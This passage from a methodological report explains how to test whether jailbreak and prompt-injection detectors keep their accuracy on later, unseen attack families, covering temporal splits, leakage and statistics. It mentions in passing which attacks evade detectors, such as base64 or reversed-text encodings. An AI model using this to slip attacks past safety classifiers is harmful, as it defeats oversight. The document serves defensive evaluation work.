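Leaving out one dataset often leaves a similar one in the training data. Fomin's collection had two datasets of plainly worded harmful requests. Accuracy on such requests was 71.1% when only one of the two was left out at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. Withholding a whole family of attacks prevents this leakage and shows how well a detector handles a type of attack it was not trained on.

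In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, the detector scored 100% on a random split but 75.5% when its training data lacked three kinds of attack. Labeling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%. The detector caught only 18.2% of attacks hidden by encodings such as base64 or reversed text. But it caught every attack of two kinds that were in its training data, even though the test set shared no attack wording or documents with the training set. Most of the 25-point drop therefore came from the missing kinds of attack, not from removing near-copies of training examples from the test set.

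The loss was also easy to repair. Adding 24 examples of two of the missing kinds raised the score on a subset of the test prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. The loss would therefore be brief for a company that labels a new family within days.

As a forecast, this design overstates the loss because it treats every later attack as new. In the example, the fine-tuned model is 10 points behind under this design, although only a quarter of the prompts from July to December belong to a new family. The design also does not measure how often new families appear.

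### A single date boundary

In a temporal split, no training prompt is later than any test prompt, so the detector can't learn from future data. This split comes closest to testing what the company wants to know, which is how a detector built in June would have done from July on. But splitting by date alone reveals little of the loss if the same families appear in both the training and test sets.

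*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) shows this with network intrusion detectors. The data cover connections recorded over five days and include six families of attack. Zaro split the connections first at random and then by time. The temporal split used the earliest 70% of each attack family and of the harmless traffic for training, and the latest 30% for testing. Zaro then repeated both splits, leaving each family out of training in turn. The table gives the share of attacks caught, with thresholds chosen to flag 1% of harmless traffic.

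| Detector | Known families, random split | Known families, temporal split | Left-out families, random split | Left-out families, temporal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.762 | 0.696 |
| XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.402 | 0.372 |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.258 | 0.182 |

Splitting by date lowered the forest's score on known families by half a percentage point, whereas leaving a family out of training lowered it by 24 points even without a date split. Doing both lowered it by 30 points. Splitting by date also raised the forest's false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.6%, so its scores on later data would be somewhat lower if that rate were held at 1%.

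Five days is too short for the small effect of the date boundary to show that age matters little for a detector used for months. Zaro's random split also leaked information, because nearly identical connections from the same attack session fell on both sides. Part of the temporal loss may come from separating those connections.

All of Zaro's detectors are flexible, so the study cannot compare flexible learners with simple ones. It does show that an easy test can hide a large difference between two models. The forest and XGBoost tied at 100% on the random split but were 36 points apart on families left out of training. Single runs were also unreliable. When port scans were the family left out, the forest caught 81% to 85% of them in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three, depending on the random sample of connections.

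The jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues sampled have the same weakness as Zaro's temporal split, because popular older jailbreaks kept appearing after the first month. In the imagined data, exploits A and C return in July, and both detectors detect them as well as before.

How much of the advantage appears to be retained also depends on the baseline. In the example, a random split within January to June gives an advantage of 10 points, so the later advantage of 2.5 points is 25% of the baseline. Leaving out each exploit in turn within the same six months gives an advantage of 1.25 points, so the same later result is 200% of the baseline. Neither baseline matches the later test, which mixes copies with new exploits. A drop from a random held-out score to a temporal one combines the loss of copies with the loss over time, and researchers can easily mistake the whole drop for drift.

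### A moving boundary

A single boundary can fall just before or just after a new family appears. Moving the boundary forward and repeating the test shows how much the result depends on where the boundary is. In the example, the advantage is 7.5 points in the second and third quarters and zero in the fourth, when exploit E arrives, so a company that ran the test only once, in September, would have found no loss.

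In this design, researchers can either retrain the detector at each boundary, as in the table, or keep the first detector and test it on each later period. Piet and colleagues used both methods, and scored their fixed detector over 28-day windows.

If the company keeps the detectors it trained on data from January to March, the fine-tuned model catches 65% of jailbreaks in the last quarter and the probe catches 67.5%. If it retrains them, both catch 70%. Retraining adds 5 points for the fine-tuned model and only 2.5 for the probe, because the fine-tuned model gains more from having seen exploit D before.

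If the training set grows at each step, though, a later detector may do better only because it had more data. Keeping the size constant, as TabReD's matched splits do, avoids this. *TESSERACT*'s rules on dates and the share of malware also apply at every step. A moving boundary still produces only one average per period, so a poor result in one period doesn't by itself show what went wrong.

### Scoring old and new families separately

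The last design keeps the date boundary but reports separate scores for later prompts from old and new families. In the example, the fine-tuned model leads by 6.7 points on old families and trails by 10 points on the new one. The combined figure of 2.5 points hides both the lead and the loss.

This matters because the share of attacks from new families varies. If that share is q, then

overall detection = (1 − q) × detection of old families + q × detection of new families

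With Zaro's temporal scores and q at 5%, the forest would catch 98.0% of attacks and XGBoost 96.7%, a lead of 1.3 points. With q at 50%, the same detectors would catch 84.6% and 68.5%, a lead of 16 points. A single temporal score therefore holds only for periods with a similar share of new families, but a company can use the separate scores to estimate catch rates for other shares.

It also helps to separate repeated exploits from new exploits in old families. In the example, only this design recovers the assumed advantages of 10, 5 and −10 points exactly.

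The drawback is that a family may have few examples. The new family has only ten prompts here, so a single prompt accounts for its 10-point gap. Zaro had only 32 test connections for one family of web attacks and drew no conclusion from them.

The staff also have to decide what counts as a new family. Exploit E hides a request by scattering it across code files. If they counted that as a kind of cipher, the test would contain no new family. They should decide this before they see the scores, because a broad definition of "old" can make a detector look worse on old families, while a narrow one can make every failure seem to be caused by novelty.

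### A prompt has more than one date

All of the temporal designs assume that each prompt has one date, but a jailbreak prompt has several. Information can leak if the split doesn't account for every one of them.

| Date | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| When someone sent the prompt | The detector trains on prompts from the future |
| When the exploit first appeared | Old exploits count as new because someone used them again |
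| When the company released the targeted chatbot | An update to the chatbot looks like aging of the detector |
| When someone labeled the prompt | Training labels contain knowledge from the test period |
| When the detector's base model was trained | The base model has already processed the later exploits |

A prompt may be sent months after its exploit first appears. Exploit A appears in January, but the company receives five of its 25 prompts after June. Splitting by sending date puts those five in the test set, while splitting by first appearance keeps all 25 in training. The first split tests the detector on the mix of old and new exploits the company will face, and the second tests it only on new ones.

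The targeted chatbot affects how prompts change over time, because attackers drop exploits that stop working. Piet and colleagues describe how the successful jailbreaks change after providers train their models to resist known ones. If the company updates its chatbot in July, the July prompts may differ from June's far more than June's did from May's. Splitting the data at the update would then measure the effect of the update more than the effect of a month passing.

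Labels can arrive long after the cases they describe, and the best figures on this delay are for malware. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the time between each app's first submission to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, and the expert report that named its family, for 8,172 malicious Android apps. About 29% of the apps appeared in a report within 90 days, and about 28% took more than a year. A detector trained on apps from January with labels from the following year therefore relies on information that nobody had in January.

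Labels also change. Bai and colleagues cite a re-scan of the older Drebin collection in which about 19% of the family labels differed from the originals. Researchers need these labels to score old and new families separately, though they don't record whether an app is malicious. For jailbreaks, a realistic test of a January detector would train it on the labels staff had assigned by January, including the mistakes. If researchers label a whole year of prompts afterwards, knowing every later exploit, they give the detector cleaner training data than the company would have had.

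### Exploits that the base model has already seen

Both of the company's detectors are built on a language model pretrained on a huge collection of text. If that text includes exploits from the test period, the temporal split leaks information about that period, even if all the labeled training prompts predate it.

This could have happened in the test by Piet and colleagues, who built their detector on Llama-3.2-3B and used prompts from February to December 2023. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, a model card that also covers the 3B version, gives December 2023 as the cutoff for pretraining data, so nearly all of the "later" exploits were in circulation before the cutoff. Many came from public websites of the kind used in pretraining collections.

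The December 2023 cutoff also covers only pretraining. Meta then trained the model further to match human preferences for helpfulness and safety, and may have used known jailbreaks to do so. A detector "trained on the first month" may therefore be built on a model already trained on exploits from the other nine months, in both pretraining and this later training.

The model card doesn't show that this happened. Raw text also comes without labels, though a forum post that introduces a prompt as a way around ChatGPT's rules comes close to labeling it. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that the pretraining data of any modern detector built on a language model includes well-known public datasets of prompt injections. They call this the largest risk that their evaluation leaves out.

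The leak would make the detector appear to hold up better on later data than it does, so the rise in missed jailbreaks from 0.2% to 5.5% may understate the true loss. The leak's effect on the fully tuned detector's advantage over the classification head is less clear, because both used the same base model and could have benefited, and the results don't show which gained more. The bias is easier to predict when the simple learner is a logistic regression on word counts, as in several of the comparisons on abusive text. That model has no pretraining, so only the flexible learner can benefit from the leak, and its advantage on later data will look more durable than it is.

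## How should the comparison be run on a safety evaluation set?

A company with a year of dated, labeled prompts could run the comparison itself. In the steps below, the company develops its detectors on prompts from January to June and tests them on prompts from July to December.

1. Build both detectors on the same base language model, one by full fine-tuning and the other by fitting a linear probe to the model's frozen activations. The base model's own training should have ended before July. Add a small neural network on the same frozen activations, which is more flexible than the probe but has identical inputs.
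2. Divide the January–June prompts into three parts, for fitting, tuning and the held-out test. Reserve some exploits entirely for the held-out test, so that it contains both familiar and new exploits, as the later test will.
3. Give every learner the same fitting prompts and the same number of tuning trials, and choose all settings on the tuning part.
4. Set each detector's alarm threshold on harmless prompts from the tuning part, for example at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Record it before anyone scores a later prompt.
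5. Run the same fitted detectors, with the same thresholds, on the held-out prompts and on the later ones. Make the two test sets about the same size, with the same share of attacks.
6. Subtract the held-out advantage from the later advantage, and calculate an interval by resampling whole exploits.
7. Train both learners again on an equally large set of prompts from just before the later test period, and run them on the same later prompts.

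The last step shows whether the age of the training data reduced the fine-tuned model's lead. Suppose the model led by 6 points on held-out prompts but leads by 3 on later ones. If the retrained detectors are 6 points apart on the later prompts, old training data explains the smaller lead. If they are also 3 points apart, a flexible learner has a smaller advantage on the later prompts even after retraining.

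The company also has to find the later attacks without relying on either detector. If its staff label only the prompts that the fine-tuned model flagged, they will miss the attacks that only the probe would have caught.

An evaluator can easily change more than flexibility in step 1. Piet and colleagues describe their TinyLlama detector as fine-tuned across the whole model, but report in their appendix that they compressed it to 4 bits and trained only small added modules. Its steep decline could have come from the compression, the use of added modules or its smaller size.

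*Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, by Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl, presents a package for a similar comparison in survival analysis. The package tests Cox regression and flexible models on identical splits, with all tuning inside the training data. It also blends the two predictions, much as a super learner does, and finds the best weight for the flexible model. The package uses only cross-validation, but the company could fit the same kind of blend in each period. If the fine-tuned model's weight fell from 0.6 to 0.1, that model would be adding little to the probe on later prompts.

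### The change in advantage

The quantity to estimate is

change = (later score of flexible − later score of simple) − (held-out score of flexible − held-out score of simple)

Suppose the fine-tuned model catches 95% of held-out attacks and the probe catches 89%. On later attacks, they catch 90% and 87%. The fine-tuned model's advantage falls from 6 points to 3, a change of −3 points.

The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, warn against using this formula when the estimates come from the same individuals. The warning applies here because an exploit that people used in both March and September contributes to the advantages measured in both months.

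Resampling whole exploits avoids the problem. The analyst draws exploits at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Each draw includes all of that exploit's prompts from both periods. The analyst then recalculates the change, repeats the procedure 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an AI safety paper, uses this method and explains that resampling single rows understates the variance in the same way as a test that treats related rows as independent.

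Resampling works less well when a few exploits account for most of the prompts. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains that the largest groups may then be over-represented in some resamples and under-represented in others. The company can limit the number of prompts per exploit, or report a second result in which every exploit counts equally.

These intervals describe two particular detectors. To learn about the two methods, the company should train each detector several times with different random seeds and resample the seeds as well. Piet and colleagues computed their intervals from ten seeds alone, so they leave out the uncertainty about which exploits were in the data.

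Labels assigned by an AI model add further uncertainty. In tests of safety and ideology, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out the variation from the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. The correct standard errors were about two to three times as large. Labeling more prompts with the same judge does not remove this error.

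The company can check its analysis before opening the later data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which applies the method to two samples of the same model, where there is no true difference. Similarly, the analyst could repeatedly split the held-out exploits at random into two pretend periods. The 95% interval for the change should exclude zero in only about 5% of these trials.

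### The trouble with ratios

The retained advantage is easier to understand than a difference, but it is much less stable because it divides by the held-out advantage. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that when the denominator is uncertain and close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value. Fieller's method gives a suitable interval by keeping every ratio r for which the later advantage minus r times the held-out advantage is not significantly different from zero.

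The table applies the method to four invented results. The retained advantage is 50% in all of them, and the detectors disagree on 8% of attacks.

| Held-out and later advantage | Independent attacks per period | Change, in points | 95% interval for retained advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 points | 1,400 | −3 ± 2.1 | 25% to 82% |
| 6 and 3 points | 240 | −3 ± 5.1 | −10% to 165% |
| 2 and 1 points | 1,400 | −1 ± 2.1 | −27% to 248% |
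| 2 and 1 points | 240 | −1 ± 5.1 | Excludes no value |

The size of the first advantage does not affect the width of the interval for the change, but when that advantage is small, the interval for the ratio becomes useless and ordinary resampling cannot fix it. Franz adds that reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite can make that interval arbitrarily unreliable. The company should therefore treat the change as the main result and decide in advance whether to report the ratio as well.

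The comparison also needs a scale, either differences or ratios, chosen in advance. If the fine-tuned model misses 5% of held-out attacks and 10% of later ones, and the probe misses 11% and 16%, the fine-tuned model leads by 6 percentage points both times. But the probe misses 2.2 times as many attacks as the fine-tuned model at first and only 1.6 times as many later, so a comparison of ratios would show the lead shrinking. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes a trial of ultrasound for hip problems, in which ultrasound reduced the share of patients who needed treatment from 97% to 68% in one group and from 32% to 28% in another. These results are compatible with an equal ratio in both groups but not with an equal difference. For a company that has to deal with every missed attack, the difference in percentage points is more useful.

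### How many attacks the test needs

The number of attacks needed depends on how often the two detectors disagree. Suppose 7% of held-out attacks get past only the probe and 1% get past only the fine-tuned model. The detectors then disagree on 8% of attacks, and the fine-tuned model has an advantage of 6 percentage points. Each attack scores 1 if only the fine-tuned model caught it, −1 if only the probe did, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is 0.08 minus the square of the advantage, or about 0.08.

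Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test cases needed to detect a difference between two models. A change in advantage involves two such differences, one in each period, so their variances add. To detect a change of 3 points with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 + 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,400 independent attacks

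Detecting a 3-point advantage in a single period would take only about 700 attacks, so detecting the change requires four times as many in total. Running both detectors on the same attacks greatly reduces the number needed. With separate attacks for each detector, detecting the change would take about 2,500 attacks per detector in each period.

A large later test set can't make up for a small held-out one. With 500 held-out attacks, the comparison can't reach 80% power however many later attacks the company collects, because the estimate of the first advantage is too uncertain.

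The 8% disagreement rate is a guess that the company should replace with its own figure. Two detectors that catch 95% and 89% of attacks disagree on at least 6% of them, and on 14.9% if their mistakes are unrelated, according to a formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*. The comparison then needs between about 1,000 and 2,600 attacks per period. An analyst can count disagreements midway and adjust the sample size without learning which detector was right more often.

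### What repeated exploits cost

All of these figures assume independent attacks, and prompts that share an exploit are not independent. If a detector misses one, it will probably miss others. When groups are equally large, the number of independent cases that a sample is worth is

effective size = number of prompts / (1 + (prompts per exploit − 1) × correlation)

Piet and colleagues sampled 3,000 of their jailbreaks from 76 exploits, or about 39.5 prompts per exploit. With a within-exploit correlation of 0.3, the divisor is about 12.5, so the 3,000 prompts carry as much information as about 240 independent ones. The true figure is lower because two of the 76 exploits never appear in the sample and a few popular ones appear very often. If the standard deviation of the number of prompts per exploit were as large as the mean, the sample would be equivalent to about 120 independent prompts.

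The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but measurements on other tests make it plausible. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for related questions. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. Two reading tests imply correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.5 if their groups are treated as equally large. These figures describe one model's scores, but the company needs the correlation in the difference between its detectors. It can estimate this from the held-out prompts.

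Adding more payloads to the same exploits barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling the 3,000 prompts to 6,000 would raise it from about 240 to 246, and no number of prompts could raise it above 253. To match 1,400 independent attacks at this correlation, the company would need about 620 exploits per period with five prompts each. That is about the same number of prompts as Piet and colleagues sampled, but from eight times as many exploits.

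Even if the 900 or so other jailbreaks in the dataset were all unrelated, the ten months would provide about 1,140 independent attacks, fewer than are needed for either period alone. With 240 independent attacks per period, the smallest change the company could detect with 80% power would be about 7 points, which is larger than the held-out advantage in this example.

### How many harmless prompts the threshold needs

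A threshold with a very low false positive rate depends on only a few harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues' dataset has 19,650 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.1% means about 20 false alarms. If false alarms follow a Poisson distribution, observing 20 is compatible with a true rate between 0.06% and 0.16%. One month of their data has about 2,000 harmless prompts, so a threshold set on that month at the same rate would depend on about two.

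The two detectors' thresholds can therefore be wrong by different amounts, and one may catch more attacks only because it flags more prompts of every kind. Each detector keeps the same threshold for both tests, so part of this error cancels when the company measures the change from one test to the other. To estimate a 0.1% false-alarm rate with a standard error one-tenth as large, the company needs about 100 false alarms, which takes about 100,000 harmless prompts.

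Labeling mistakes matter more at such low false-alarm rates. Ten jailbreaks among the 19,650 prompts labeled harmless could account for half of the apparent false alarms. Staff should read the highest-scoring of these prompts from each detector without knowing which detector gave the high score.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas for error bars greatly understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. This also applies to separate scores for new attack families, which may have only a few dozen prompts each.

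### Three results to report separately

The company should report performance at the fixed threshold, ranking and calibration separately, because a loss in each has a different remedy.

The shares of attacks caught and harmless prompts flagged at the fixed threshold reflect what users would have experienced. Suppose that on later prompts the fine-tuned model catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.3% of harmless prompts, while the probe catches 87% and flags 0.1%. The fine-tuned model's 3-point lead may come entirely from flagging more prompts. To check, the analyst can reset both thresholds so that each detector flags 0.1% of later harmless prompts, then compare them again. If this restores the original lead, the company needs only a new threshold, which it can set without any new attacks.

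If the lead is still gone after the reset, the fine-tuned model has become worse relative to the probe at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, and the company will probably have to retrain it. The AUROC also measures ranking, but most of its weight is on false positive rates that no company would accept, so two detectors with AUROCs of 0.99 may catch very different shares of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

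Calibration matters if the company uses the probabilities themselves, for example by sending every prompt with an estimated risk above 30% to a human reviewer. The company then has to test calibration on data with the same share of attacks as its real traffic. About a sixth of the prompts in Piet and colleagues' dataset are jailbreaks, so a detector calibrated on it would greatly overestimate the risk in traffic where one prompt in a thousand is an attack.

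A test set that is large enough for one of these measures may be too small for another. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, calculated the sample sizes needed for medical models with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85. Depending on the model and how common the outcome was, it took 60 to 170 patients with the outcome to get a standard error below 0.025 for the AUROC, and 40 to 280 to get one below 0.15 for the calibration slope. These numbers are for measuring one model once, and measuring a change in the gap between two models takes many more.

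With several measures, learners and later months, at least one comparison will probably look significant by chance. The company should name one main comparison beforehand, such as the change in the share of attacks caught at the fixed threshold over July to December. For the others, it can use software such as *evalci* (2026), which corrects for every comparison made, including those an analyst would not report.

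### Reading the result

The company also has to decide in advance how large a loss would matter. In the table below, that threshold is 3 points, and the held-out advantage is 6 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 7.5. The intervals are calculated for 1,400 independent attacks per period.

| Later advantage | Change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 (4.3 to 7.3) | −0.2 (−2.3 to 1.9) | Survived: a loss of 3 points is ruled out |
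| 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | −3.5 (−5.6 to −1.4) | Shrank: there was a loss, but the flexible learner still leads |
| 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) | −5.7 (−7.8 to −3.6) | Vanished: there was a loss, and any remaining gap is under 3 points |
| −3.0 (−4.5 to −1.5) | −9.0 (−11.1 to −6.9) | Reversed: the simple learner now leads |
| 4.2 (2.7 to 5.7) | −1.8 (−3.9 to 0.3) | Inconclusive: both no loss and a loss of over 3 points are possible |

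If the held-out interval includes zero, the test is inconclusive, because the flexible learner may never have had an advantage to lose.

To conclude that the advantage survived, the company has to rule out the loss that it said would matter. Finding no statistically significant change is not enough. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials are rarely large enough to detect differences in effect between groups, so tests for these differences can give a false sense of consistency. If the true change is zero, 1,400 independent attacks per period give the company an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss.

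An advantage that was significant in the held-out test but not in the later one may also not have shrunk. Altman and Bland give an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment reduced the risk of fractures by a significant 33% in younger women and a non-significant 12% in older women. But when they compared the two effects directly, the ratio of the relative risks was 0.76, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.17. The trials therefore provided no good evidence that the benefit differed with age.

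### What to publish

Medical researchers have a checklist for reporting prediction models, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, updated to cover machine learning. Most of its items carry over to safety classifiers with small changes:

| The checklist asks for | For a jailbreak detector |
|---|---|
| Dates of data collection | When each exploit first appeared, when someone sent and labeled each prompt, and when the base model's training ended |
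| The size of the study and the reason for it | The number of distinct exploits and prompts in each period, with the assumed disagreement and correlation |
| Model building and tuning | The number of trials for each learner and the prompts used to choose between them |
| The origin of any threshold | Its value, the date it was set and the number of harmless prompts above it |
| Differences between development and test data | The mix of attack families, languages and sources in each period, and any change in the policy that defines harm |
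| Variation between hospitals or other groups | Results for each attack family and source |

None of the checklist's 52 detailed items covers how the gap between two models changed over time. A report of this comparison should therefore add the four scores, the two advantages and the change in advantage, each with its interval.

The company should also keep every detector's score for every prompt, with a label for the exploit, because no one can resample exploits from averages. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the researchers had saved only the overall rate for some sets of 670 model answers, so they could not resample the answers and based the confidence intervals for those sets on the 52 prompts behind them.
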